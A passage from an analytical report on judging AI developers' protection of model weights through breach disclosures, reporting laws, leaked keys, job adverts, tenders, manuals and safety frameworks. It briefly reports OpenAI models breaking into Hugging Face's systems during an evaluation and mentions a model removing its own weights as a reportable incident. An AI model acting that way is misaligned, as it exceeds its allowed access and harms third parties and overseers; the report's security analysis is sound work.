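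The Norwegian tests offer a model for such a study. The same team of testers could attack public research institutes and private technology firms of similar size, with the same time limit and target, such as a dummy file the size of a model's weights. If 60 percent of the public bodies and 30 percent of the firms lost the file, researchers would need only about 40 organisations of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Comparing actual breaches would take many hundreds of organisations, because serious breaches are much rarer than successful test attacks.

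Agencies could also measure the effect of their help by offering threat briefings and attack tests to half of a group of developers a year before the other half, then having outside testers attack both halves and comparing the results. Any one country has so few developers that several governments would have to cooperate, which intelligence agencies may be reluctant to do.

An audit office could publish useful evidence much sooner by examining one public AI developer. It could report whether the developer meets SL3's limits on where copies of the weights are kept, how fast data can leave and how many people can copy the weights. Publishing a yes or no for each limit would give an attacker little help. If the developer is a private company, the government could make the auditor's access a condition of the next grant.

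## Breach disclosures and exposed credentials

State auditors will examine few AI developers, but any developer can suffer a break-in that becomes public. A developer with several public break-ins can have better security than one with a clean record, because a developer that finds and discloses intrusions generates more bad press than one that does neither.

### Intrusions, detection and disclosure

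The public learns of a breach only if an attacker succeeds, somebody notices and somebody publishes. The expected number of disclosed breaches is therefore:

disclosed breaches = successful intrusions × share detected × share disclosed

The share disclosed is the fraction of detected intrusions that become public, whoever reveals them. The table uses invented numbers for two labs.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
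|---|---|---|
| Successful intrusions | 5 | 20 |
| Share detected | 80% | 25% |
| Intrusions the lab knows about | 4 | 5 |
| Share disclosed | 75% | 20% |
| Disclosed breaches | 3 | 1 |

Lab B has four times as many intrusions as Lab A but a third as many disclosures. A reader can't work out the number of intrusions from the number of disclosures alone. One disclosed breach could come from one intrusion at a lab that finds and publishes everything, or from 20 at a lab like B.

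Even ordinary companies struggle to detect intrusions. The security firm Mandiant reported in *M-Trends 2025* that 57 percent of the organisations whose intrusions it investigated first heard about them from someone else, sometimes the attackers. This counts only intrusions that somebody noticed, so organisations probably detect fewer than 43 percent of all intrusions themselves.

Disclosure also depends on the type of attacker. Ransomware gangs publish stolen files to pressure their victims, while intelligence agencies want their breaches to stay secret. Disclosed breaches, like insurance claims, are therefore weak evidence about defences at SL4.

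### Duties to report

Laws that require developers to report breaches could raise the share that is disclosed. But most of the laws that might apply to an AI developer either don't cover the theft of model weights or keep the reports confidential.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | State-backed developers | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Access to weights that causes death or injury; some other serious harms | 15 days | Only those with very large models | Anonymised yearly totals, from 2027 |
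| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | 72 hours | As in California; public bodies probably exempt | Anonymised yearly totals, from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents with the most powerful models | Five days for stolen weights, under a voluntary code | Yes, including public bodies | Nothing by default |
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | Significant incidents in listed sectors | Warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 | Some | A notice, if the authorities think it necessary |
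| EU data protection regulation (GDPR) | Breaches of personal data that put people at risk | 72 hours | Yes | Those at high risk hear directly |
| American securities law | Incidents that matter to investors | Four business days | Only listed companies | The filing itself |

Under California's *SB 53* (2025), a lab must report unauthorised access to model weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A foreign agency could copy a lab's best model and use it for espionage without the lab having to tell the state. The lab would have to report if the stolen model later contributed to a catastrophe, but by then the report would be of little use as a warning. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

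New York nearly adopted a broader rule. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the bill that legislators passed in June 2025 covered the theft, accidental release or escape of weights whenever there was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The governor then negotiated an amendment that brought the definition into line with California's, and she signed it in March 2026. The law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the new state office can still issue rules requiring more information after an incident. Such rules could make the reports more informative without another vote by legislators.

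Both laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (additions and multiplications), and few state-backed developers are likely to have one. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 6.3 × 10^24 operations, about a sixteenth of the threshold. A.X K2's total is harder to estimate because large models often use only some of their parameters for each token.

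The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also defines who can be a developer. Its list of "persons" includes companies and corporations and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that the act doesn't cover a government institute but might cover a company with a government shareholder. The act also exempts academic research at New York's colleges and the Empire AI Consortium, a state-funded computing partnership that is New York's nearest equivalent to the consortium behind Apertus.

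The EU AI Act goes further on both points. Its definition of a provider includes public authorities, and it presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Providers of such models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025, which Mistral has signed, counts it as a serious incident if an attacker or the model itself removes the weights. By the estimate above, Apertus falls a little short of the 10^25 threshold as well.

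NIS2 covers organisations in listed sectors, and training AI models isn't one of them. A developer that also sells cloud services would be covered, and so would a central government ministry. Research organisations are covered if they aim to exploit their results commercially, but universities are covered only where a member state has chosen to add them. Two European institutes doing the same work could therefore have different duties.

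GDPR applies to public and private bodies, but it protects personal data, not trade secrets. Model weights normally contain no readable records, but the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. The theft of a model could therefore in principle be a personal data breach. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the notification deadline to 96 hours and dropping the duty to notify regulators of lower-risk breaches, which would make the regulators' records less complete.

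Only securities law routinely makes breach reports public, and the US attorney general can still delay a filing on national security grounds. Few state-backed developers besides SK Telecom have investors to inform, and for most of the others no law guarantees that the public would learn of a theft of model weights.

### Incidents at the commercial labs

In early 2023 an intruder got into an internal messaging system at OpenAI and took details of the company's technology from staff discussions. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that the intruder had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because they believed the intruder had taken no customer information and was probably a private individual. The public did not learn of the incident for more than a year, and none of the AI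 laws in the table would have required OpenAI to report it.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter essay, lists three incidents at Anthropic within a few weeks. In March 2026 a misconfigured content management system revealed the existence of an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, and later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. Neither exposure required a break-in, so the formula above, which starts with intrusions, would miss both. In April an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given a contractor, on the day the company launched the model's limited release. Access through an account lets someone use a model but doesn't give them its weights.

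In October 2026, researchers at the startup Cathedral sent AI agents into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), the agents got inside in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed that the intrusion had exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations, and accused Cathedral of overstating the risk. Security researchers want to publish their successes, so nearly all of their break-ins become known. A lab that many researchers target will therefore look less secure than one they ignore.

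Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described a break-in earlier that week by a system of AI agents. The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) published its own account of the incident, which had happened while it was evaluating its models. From the early days of its response, OpenAI had worked with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check what the models had done in both companies' networks. Many state-backed developers distribute their open models through Hugging Face, so an intruder who altered files there could harm those models' users without touching the developers' own systems.

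### The computing centres in May 2020

The nearest European comparison is older and involves scientific supercomputers, which are now also used to train models. On 11 May 2020 the University of Edinburgh closed ARCHER, Britain's national academic supercomputer, to its users after attackers exploited its login machines. The same day, the network that coordinates scientific computing in the German state of Baden-Württemberg shut down five clusters because of similar incidents. Over the next few days the Leibniz centre near Munich and the Jülich research centre also took machines offline. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which now hosts the machine used to train Apertus, cut off outside access on 16 May.

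The security team of EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, published technical signs of the attack so that other centres could look for it. The attackers had used researchers' stolen login credentials to move from centre to centre and mine cryptocurrency on the machines. Edinburgh replaced all its users' passwords and login keys.

The attackers took credentials and processor time. The centres did not report stolen research data, but that isn't strong evidence that the data was safe. Outside analysts thought the attackers had gained administrator rights on some machines, and an administrator can usually read anything stored there. Attackers looking for an unreleased model rather than computing time might have found one.

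These centres disclosed far sooner than OpenAI did in 2023, mainly because thousands of researchers at other institutions lost access to their work, and the centres could hardly close a national facility without explaining why. A private lab that isolates one internal server has nobody outside to inform. The academic centres' openness also made them easier to attack, because one researcher often has accounts at several centres and each account is a possible way in.

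For a developer that trains on shared public machines, the episode is evidence that a high share of breaches are disclosed. It is much weaker evidence of how well the centres prevent breaches today, since they have replaced many of the machines and changed their login rules. Some centres now ask for a second proof of identity, which would have made the stolen credentials less useful.

### Whether anyone has stolen model weights

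The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND's two examples of leaks, from Meta and Mistral, do not contradict this if theft means breaking in, because in both cases someone who had received the model legitimately appears to have passed it on.

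The closest case since then is Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and adapts models for more than 10,000 customers. It had two breaches in October 2026. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company's finding that the first breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, lists unfinished model weights among the data the intruders accessed, and Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, also mentions weights.

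This is probably the first publicly confirmed case of criminals breaking into an AI company and reaching private weights. It still falls short of the evidence sought for the *International AI Safety Report*. The words "affected" and "accessed" don't establish that anyone copied a complete file. The models belonged to customers and were unfinished, and many were probably adapted versions of open models that anyone can download. The attackers also seem to have wanted something other than the weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) links the breaches to "LLMJacking", in which criminals steal access to language models and resell it while the victim pays the bill.

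No leading commercial lab had confirmed a theft of its weights by early December 2026. That is weaker evidence against theft by states than against theft by criminals. A criminal would probably sell or publish the model and somebody would notice, as happened with Meta's, whereas a state would keep it to itself. If, to use invented numbers, labs detected 30 percent of thefts by intelligence agencies and 10 percent of the detected ones became public, each theft would have a 3 percent chance of coming to light. After ten thefts, there would still be a 74 percent chance that the public knew of none.

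The Fireworks breach also shows that early notices can understate an incident. In its first bulletin, on 9 October, the company confirmed only that intruders had reached internal keys, and said it had seen no sign that account or model data had leaked, according to 杨. Someone assessing Fireworks in mid-October would have recorded a minor incident with no loss of models. The broader account came a month later. Notion, a software company and Fireworks customer, describes a similar experience in *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). On 2 November Fireworks told Notion that the intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Four days later Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved, and on 8 November it confirmed a set that included customers' chats with Notion's AI.

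The second Fireworks breach came through an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines. A state-backed developer that rents computers faces the same risk, and its government may have no power to make the cloud company explain a breach.

### Keys left in public code

Outsiders can find some security failures even if the developer doesn't disclose them. Programs often identify themselves with a key, a long string of characters that works like a password. Engineers sometimes publish code that contains a key, and deleting the key later doesn't fully remove it, because the usual tools for sharing code keep every earlier version. Anyone can search published code for these keys.

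In December 2023 the security firm Lasso Security reported that it had searched Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub for the characters that begin Hugging Face's keys. Lasso sent each key it found to a Hugging Face service that returns the owner's identity and permissions. It found 1,681 working keys, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Google and Microsoft. Of the key holders, 655 had permission to change files, and some of them could change files belonging to one of 77 organisations.

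The models that Lasso Security could have altered included BLOOM, an open model from 2022 that an international group of researchers trained on a French state supercomputer. The group was a temporary collaboration, not a government institute, but public funds paid for much of its computing. It is the closest to a state-backed developer among the scan's named examples. Anyone could already download the weights, so the risk was that someone would tamper with the model rather than steal it.

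Wiz, another security firm, published a broader search in November 2025 of the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies. It searched their current code, old versions, deleted copies and the personal accounts of staff. It found working keys or other secrets from 65 percent of the companies. One key gave access to about a thousand private models. Almost half of Wiz's warnings either never reached the company or got no reply. The list contained no government institutes or university consortia, so the result is not direct evidence about them.

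If about two-thirds of prominent AI companies have leaked a key, finding one from a state-backed developer hardly distinguishes it from the others. The number of leaks also depends on how much code an organisation publishes. Suppose one developer has 200 public code projects and four leaked keys, and another has five projects and one leaked key. The first has more leaks in total but only two per 100 projects, compared with 20 for the second. A scan that doesn't adjust for the number of projects will make open developers, including many state-backed ones, look worse than they should.

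The time a developer takes to cancel a leaked key may be better evidence of its security than the number of leaks, since any organisation can have a careless engineer. In 2025 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that an xAI employee had published a key to at least 60 of the company's private or specially adapted models. The security firm GitGuardian warned the employee on 2 March, and the key still worked on 30 April. A well-run developer should notice such a mistake or act on a warning within hours.

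Even a quick response to a leaked key is mainly evidence of basic competence, which separates SL1 from SL2. At SL3, a leaked key should not be enough to copy the weights, because the developer limits who can reach them and how fast data can leave. A key that gave direct access to a private model would be a much worse sign, because it would suggest that one of those limits was missing.

### Why more disclosures can go with better security

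*SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (Woods and Böhme, 2021) reviews studies of cyber risk and finds that simple comparisons were often misleading. In some studies, organisations that spent more on security or updated their software more frequently had more breaches. This is because breaches depend on how many attackers are interested (threat) and how much they can attack (exposure), as well as on security. Large, valuable organisations attract more attacks and therefore buy more protection. Researchers who accounted for threat and exposure found that better security was associated with fewer compromises, most clearly when they used several indicators of security instead of one.

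If a famous lab faces 100 serious attacks a year, of which 2 percent succeed, and a little-known institute faces ten, of which 10 percent succeed, the lab will have two breaches and the institute one, although an attack on the institute is five times as likely to work. This matters for any comparison with state-backed developers, because the strongest labs probably face many more attacks than a university consortium that gives its models away.

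Better detection adds to the distortion. If Lab B in the earlier table caught 50 percent of intrusions instead of 25, its disclosures would rise from one to two with no change in the number of break-ins. The events of May 2020 may be a real example. After a few centres published what to look for, others searched their own machines, which raised the number of known victims.

Some developers disclose many breaches because attackers keep getting in, so a long list is not in itself a good sign. A disclosure is a good sign if the developer's own staff found the intruder quickly and could soon establish what the intruder had reached. 杨 reports that Fireworks detected its second breach on the day the intruders reached its development machines, but the company then needed about two weeks to give Notion a final list of the affected data. Repeated corrections to such a list may mean that the company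 kept too few records of who had opened which files.

Several years without a disclosed breach are modest evidence that little has happened if the developer has promptly disclosed small incidents before, but they are almost no evidence if it has never disclosed anything and has no legal duty to do so.

### What would settle the matter

Dividing a lab's public breaches by the share of intrusions it detects, and then by the share of detected intrusions it discloses, gives an estimate of its total intrusions. Both shares can be measured. Lab A detects 80% of intrusions and discloses 75% of those, so dividing its three disclosed breaches by 0.8 and then by 0.75 gives the original five intrusions.

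A developer could measure how often it detects theft by hiring testers to copy a dummy file the size of its model weights, using a different method each time and without warning the security team. If the team noticed 16 of 20 attempts, the estimated detection rate would be 80 percent, with a plausible range of about 56 to 94 percent. That estimate is imprecise, but it would easily distinguish Lab A from Lab B. The testers would need to imitate patient, well-funded attackers, since a team that catches noisy criminals may miss an intelligence agency.

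Estimating the share of breaches that become public requires a regulator. A law could require every developer above a certain size to report all unauthorised access to private weights in confidence, whether or not anyone was hurt. The regulator could then publish the total each year, and outsiders could compare it with the cases they already knew about. Ten confidential reports and two public cases would suggest that about 20 percent become public. California and New York already have an office to receive reports and a duty to publish yearly totals, so they would mainly need to change the definition of an incident. The rule would also have to cover state-backed developers, which in New York would mean removing the word "nongovernmental" from its law.

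A university group could start searching for exposed keys now, without anyone's permission. It could apply Wiz's method to 20 state-backed developers and 20 commercial ones, adjust for the amount of public code, report every key to its owner and record how long each stayed valid. The group would need legal advice before testing keys, because using someone else's key, even briefly, can be a crime in some countries. It could instead leave testing to the service that issued the key.

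## Job adverts, tenders and technical documents

Reading a developer's job adverts carries none of the legal risk of testing its leaked keys, and even a developer that never discloses a breach usually has to advertise jobs. Adverts, purchase notices and user manuals can also reveal details that a developer would leave out of a security policy, because the people who write them are trying to recruit someone, buy something or help users log in. It is hard to work out what these details imply about how well the developer protects its model weights.

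### What a security advert reveals

An advert for a security job can show that an employer has a particular security function, which attackers and tools it has in mind, how much experience it wants and what the job pays. Anthropic's *Security Engineer* advert shows all of these. The job is in threat intelligence (finding out who is likely to attack and how), on a team that already detects and responds to attacks. Anthropic asks for at least five years' experience and deep knowledge of particular state-backed or criminal groups, and offers $320,000 to $405,000 a year.

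OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* is the equivalent advert for insider threats. The engineer would write rules to detect staff who misuse their access or steal intellectual property, and would help the legal and personnel departments investigate them. OpenAI offers $266,000 to $385,000 plus shares. RAND expects a developer at SL3 to stop insiders, so the advert is relevant to the security of model weights. But it doesn't show how many people at OpenAI can copy the weights or whether the detection rules work.

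Comparing adverts over time can be more informative than reading a single one. According to Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, OpenAI advertised in early 2024 for an insider risk investigator with at least three years' experience, at $140,000 to $275,000. By November 2026 it wanted a senior investigator with eight years' experience and a US security clearance, at $230,400 to $500,000. OpenAI has clearly raised its ambitions, though some of the extra pay may reflect a tighter market for these investigators.

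Employers advertise to fill gaps as well as to expand. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) point out that a team with 20 open posts could be large and growing or might not exist yet. One advert can lead to ten hires or to none. Anthropic, for example, first published its advert *Staff+ Application Security Engineer* (2025) in January 2025 and still listed it in August 2026. It may have hired several people through the advert, or it may have been unable to fill the job.

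Denain and Hutcheson think job adverts reveal most when a company starts something new, such as OpenAI's work on a portable device with a camera. This is probably true of security too. A developer's first advert for an insider-threat specialist is much more informative than its twentieth, because it shows that the developer has started to take the problem seriously.

### Research that uses adverts

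In the most relevant study, *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (2022), Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether companies advertise more security jobs after a breach. They matched about 200 million American job adverts from 2010 to 2020 with public records of data breaches. Their final sample contained 1,435 companies that had suffered a breach and 87,628 that had not. They compared the change in each breached company's adverts after its breach with the change at unaffected companies over the same period, so that a general rise in security hiring would not distort the result.

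After a breach, companies were two percentage points more likely to advertise a security job in a given month, and the effect was strongest three months after the announcement. Bana and colleagues found no such effect for breaches of physical records, such as paper files, which makes it more likely that the digital breaches caused the extra adverts. Advertising for legal and public relations jobs rose by a similar amount. An earlier version of the study, *Cybersecurity Hiring in Response to Data Breaches* (2021), found that the public relations adverts came sooner than the security ones.

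A burst of security adverts is therefore at most a very weak sign of a recent breach. Suppose, with an invented baseline, that a company has a 30 percent chance of advertising a security job in an ordinary month and a 32 percent chance after a breach. Someone who had put the chance of a recent breach at 10 percent should raise it only to about 10.6 percent after seeing an advert. The unadjusted figures also suggest a weak link, since security adverts at breached companies rose by 31 percent between the six months before the breach and the six months after, while adverts of all kinds rose by 26 percent.

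Legal pressure has a larger effect. Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum studied two British reforms in *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement* (2023). In 2015 the government made it easier for the privacy regulator to fine companies, and in 2018 the maximum fine rose from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The researchers used more than 5,000 of the regulator's actions to identify the industries it watched most closely, and compared them with other industries in the same local labour markets. In the closely watched industries, the share of job adverts asking for security skills rose by 26 percent after the first reform and by up to 52 percent after the second.

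The increase came from companies that handle a lot of data, so it probably reflects concern about personal records more than trade secrets. State-backed developers may feel less of this pressure, since EU law lets each country decide whether its regulator can fine public bodies. A public institute may therefore post few security adverts because it has less to fear from the regulator than a company does.

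Both studies use adverts to measure what employers intend. Neither compares adverts with the results of attack tests, so they don't show that organisations with more security adverts are harder to break into. Adverts also miss outsourced work, as Bana and colleagues acknowledge. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era* (2026), a study of American privacy jobs, treats adverts as "institutional signals" and not as a count of people employed.

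### The labs' recruits from intelligence agencies

Leading commercial AI labs have been hiring people with counterintelligence experience. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reports figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. OpenAI's number rose from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. Huxiu cites the same numbers, but its Chinese wording could refer to openings instead of hires, and openings would not show that the labs had filled the jobs.

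Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarises a Financial Times report from 24 November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles. Since August 2025, its head of corporate security has been Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. In its filing to investors, Anthropic writes that people using false identities have applied for jobs there and that it expects more to do so. It also warns that foreign states could pressure employees after they join.

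This is good evidence that both companies take espionage seriously and can pay for experienced people. It may also bring them closer to one SL4 requirement, a security team with at least ten people who have worked either against state-level hackers or as one, depending on what the recruits did before. A former NSA hacker would count towards the ten, but a former FBI manager who is excellent at running investigations might lack the technical experience RAND has in mind.

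Well-known appointees from the intelligence agencies are weaker evidence of good security, because someone who knows how an agency works can help a company sell to it as well as defend against its foreign counterparts. Paul Nakasone, who once ran the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board, and the former CIA deputy director David Cohen sits on an advisory council at Anthropic. Neither position involves guarding weights. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) connects the rush to hire intelligence veterans with contracts from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which AI companies may need if their stock market values fall. Denain and Hutcheson counted ten adverts for government sales jobs at each of OpenAI and Anthropic in March 2026, which is consistent with that motive.

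Some of the hiring may also be a response to security incidents, as in the study by Bana and colleagues. In October 2026 US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty. But Revelio's numbers cover the whole year up to mid-November, so one incident in October is unlikely to explain most of the increase.

The ratings that placed both labs at or just below SL3 appeared less than a month after these hiring figures. New staff need time to have an effect, so a lab can recruit heavily in this way and still be well below SL4. The same would be true of a state-backed developer that hired from its own country's agencies.

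### Public institutes and the centres that host them

Adverts from public AI institutes are much scarcer, and the relevant ones may come from a different employer. The Swiss consortium trained Apertus on a machine at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which the university ETH Zurich operates, so CSCS recruits many of the people who protect the machine. In its *IT Security Analyst (f/m/d)* advert, CSCS seeks someone to help its security officer develop and run the technical strategy, and explains that security is becoming essential as supercomputing and cloud services converge. In *IAM Architect (m/f/d), Lugano or Zürich*, it offers a permanent post designing the systems that control who can access what. This advert is more relevant than one for a general security post because access control is central to protecting weights.

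The two adverts show that CSCS has a security officer and treats access control as specialist work, but they do not show how large the team is. They also do not set CSCS apart from other academic centres. The University of Basel's *IT Security Engineer* advert is for a similar job at a research computing centre that serves more than 2,000 researchers and does not train a national model.

Pay is even harder to compare. California and New York require employers to state a pay range in job adverts, so the labs' figures are public because of the law rather than unusual openness. Swiss law has no such rule. A European Union directive that member states had to implement by June 2026 entitles applicants to know the pay range before an interview, but employers don't have to put it in the advert. Outsiders can sometimes look up a university's salary scale, but it gives a broad range for each grade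 and may leave out special allowances for scarce skills.

A simple count of open security posts can be misleading. In an invented example, a company with 3,000 staff has 60 open security posts and an institute with 150 staff has three, but each has open posts equal to 2 percent of its workforce. The table also shows how long each employer takes to fill a post.

| | Company | Institute |
|---|---|---|
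| Staff | 3,000 | 150 |
| Open security posts | 60 | 3 |
| Open posts as a share of staff | 2% | 2% |
| Time to fill a post | 3 months | 12 months |
| Security hires per year | 240 | 3 |
| Hires per year as a share of staff | 8% | 2% |
| RAND's minimum security team at SL3 | 150 | 24 |

Relative to its size, the company hires four times as fast as the institute. RAND's minimum of two dozen people would also be harder for the institute to reach, because it equals 16 percent of the institute's staff and 5 percent of the company's. On these numbers, the institute looks much worse.

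But if the institute trains its models at a host centre that has six open security posts of its own, it is better to assess the centre separately and ask which copies of the weights it holds. The institute's own three posts would then matter mainly for its laptops, code and office systems. Adding all six of the centre's posts would raise the institute's share from 2 to 6 percent, which is too generous if the centre also serves hundreds of other projects. If the institute uses a quarter of the machine, counting a quarter of the six posts would give 3 percent, but this is also wrong because a good login system protects every user fully, however little of the machine each one uses.

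Intelligence agencies don't publicise the help they give, so a state-backed developer may be better protected than its job adverts suggest. But outsiders can't tell which developers receive this help, so it would be a mistake to assume that all of them do.

### What tenders reveal

Public bodies also have to announce many of their purchases. In 2026 and 2027, European Union rules require a notice for service contracts worth more than about €140,000 for central government or €216,000 for most other public bodies. A notice for security monitoring typically covers what the supplier must watch, during what hours and how quickly it must respond. After awarding the contract, the buyer usually publishes the winner's name and often the price.

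A tender for round-the-clock monitoring is reasonable evidence that an institute will have someone watching its systems at night. Like a job advert, it can also be evidence that nobody is doing the work yet. The award notice is better evidence, and a renewal is better still, because it suggests the service has been running for years.

Some of the most interesting purchases fall below the thresholds. A ten-day penetration test at €1,500 a day would cost €15,000 and need no notice at this level, though some countries also publish smaller contracts. Three years of monitoring at €100,000 a year would cost €300,000 and need one. So a lack of notices for penetration tests is almost no evidence that an institute doesn't do them. Public bodies can also buy through agreements that another agency has already negotiated, and governments can exempt purchases that affect essential security interests.

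Hajizada, Adams and Moore (2024) tried to measure security from purchases on a much larger scale in *Construction and Analysis of a Large-Scale Firm-Level Cybersecurity Posture Dataset*. They used a commercial database of companies' installed software, which tracks 506 security products, and sorted the products into the five functions of a widely used American framework: identifying what needs protection, protecting it, detecting attacks, responding and recovering. Only 2.4 percent of companies had products for all five.

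About 46 percent of the companies had software for managing identities and access, so a tender for it hardly distinguishes one buyer from another. Only 5 percent had software for preventing data loss, which is designed to stop confidential files from leaving the company. A tender for that would be more informative, because it is more unusual and closer to what SL3 requires. The database relies on surveys and probably misses some products, so the true shares are likely to be higher.

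A purchase doesn't show that anyone has set the product up properly. An institute could run a data-loss prevention product for years in a mode that only records large transfers, and its tender would look the same as one from an institute that blocks them. Hajizada and colleagues measure the range of a company's defences but do not establish whether companies with a wider range suffer fewer breaches.

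### What a user manual reveals

Shared computing centres publish manuals because thousands of researchers need to know how to use the machines. According to CSCS's online documentation in 2025, users had to prove their identity in two ways, obtain a key that expired after 24 hours, and connect through a separate entry machine. They could not log in with only a password or a key they had made themselves. The documentation also covered where to store files, including temporary storage from which the centre automatically deletes files that nobody has used for some time.

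In May 2020 attackers used researchers' stolen credentials to move between European centres. The newer login rules support a fairly strong inference that a stolen key would be useful for a day at most, unless the thief could also pass the second identity check. A manual is more reliable than a policy document on such points, because researchers who follow wrong instructions can't log in and will complain.

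According to the manual, CSCS offers Globus, a service for moving large research files between institutions. The larger Apertus model takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. At an assumed speed of one gigabyte per second, someone with access to the file could copy it in under two and a half minutes. At the 400 kilobytes an hour in RAND's example for SL3, it would take about 40 years. This suggests that the ordinary user environment at CSCS would not meet SL3 for weights, though it isn't a sign of carelessness, since researchers need fast transfers.

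The inference applies only to ordinary accounts. A project could keep unreleased checkpoints in a separate area with stricter rules, and the centre would have no reason to describe that area to everyone. Manuals also omit most administrative details, such as how administrators monitor logins or who can read users' files. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the short-lived keys may matter more than the fast transfers, because they make it harder for an intruder to tamper with the model before release.

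Commercial labs publish no comparable documents about the clusters on which they train their models, and they can buy monitoring or attack tests without announcing it. An outsider can therefore find out that a public centre allows fast downloads but cannot check whether OpenAI or Anthropic does. Manuals and tenders add to the bias that already makes audited public bodies look worse. Job adverts create the opposite bias, because the labs post more of them, with more detail and stated pay. Someone comparing the two should use only the kinds of evidence that both sides publish, or at least not treat missing evidence from one side as a good or bad sign.

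### What would settle the matter

Developers could replace most of this guesswork by publishing how many security staff they employ, how many security posts are vacant and how long vacancies last. A developer that relies on a host centre could publish the centre's figures too. These figures would be little use to an attacker, and an audit office or accountant could confirm them from payroll records.

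Researchers could test whether adverts and tenders predict real security by scoring ordinary organisations on their adverts, purchases and manuals, then comparing the scores with how well each organisation does in a dummy-file test. About 30 organisations would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. A correlation of 0.3, which would still make adverts and tenders slightly useful, would require about 85 for the same chance. Including both companies and public bodies would also show whether the same score means the same thing for each.

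## Published safety frameworks and the scores given to them

A safety framework is a developer's deliberate public account of its security, unlike job adverts, tenders and manuals, which reveal it by accident. It sets out which model abilities trigger which safeguards, including protection of the weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first framework to September 2023. Sixteen companies promised frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later, but only twelve had published one by December 2025. All twelve cover weight security except the one from Naver, a South Korean internet company.

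### Two sets of security levels

G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, published its framework in February 2025. The framework has its own four security levels, which rise with a model's ability to help with biological weapons or hacking. Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels and recommends one for each dangerous ability. The table shows both sets of levels, but levels with the same number are not equivalent.

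| Level | What G42 wants the level to achieve | Models for which Google DeepMind recommends RAND's level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No special protection; open release is possible | None |
| 2 | Theft "highly unlikely", even by state-sponsored groups | Those that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation |
| 3 | Resist concerted attempts at theft with state support | Those that could greatly speed up AI research |
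| 4 | The same, in almost the same words | Those that could automate AI research |

G42's level 2, the second of four, is far more ambitious than RAND's SL2, which should stop professionals who attack opportunistically. Keeping out the intelligence agencies of leading states would take roughly SL4, and the December ratings put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Taken literally, G42 promises more security at level 2 than either company has achieved.

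The measures look too modest for that aim. In a summary on its website, G42 lists access controls and simulated attacks at level 2, and encryption only from level 3. RAND expects strong encryption of every copy at SL2. The summary may leave out some measures, but the mismatch suggests that G42 chose an impressive goal without working out what it would require. Levels 3 and 4 also have nearly the same goal, so it is unclear what extra protection a level 4 model would get.

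Google DeepMind's reference to RAND is more useful, because a reader can look up RAND's controls, such as the limit of 20 people who can copy the weights at SL3. But Google DeepMind refers only to goals and principles in line with RAND's and expects the concrete measures to change a lot, so it has not promised to apply that limit. Google DeepMind (2025) described the recommendations as the minimum for the whole field and said its own practice might exceed them. For SL4, it thinks the field has to act together. A reader therefore can't tell from the framework which level Google DeepMind has reached.

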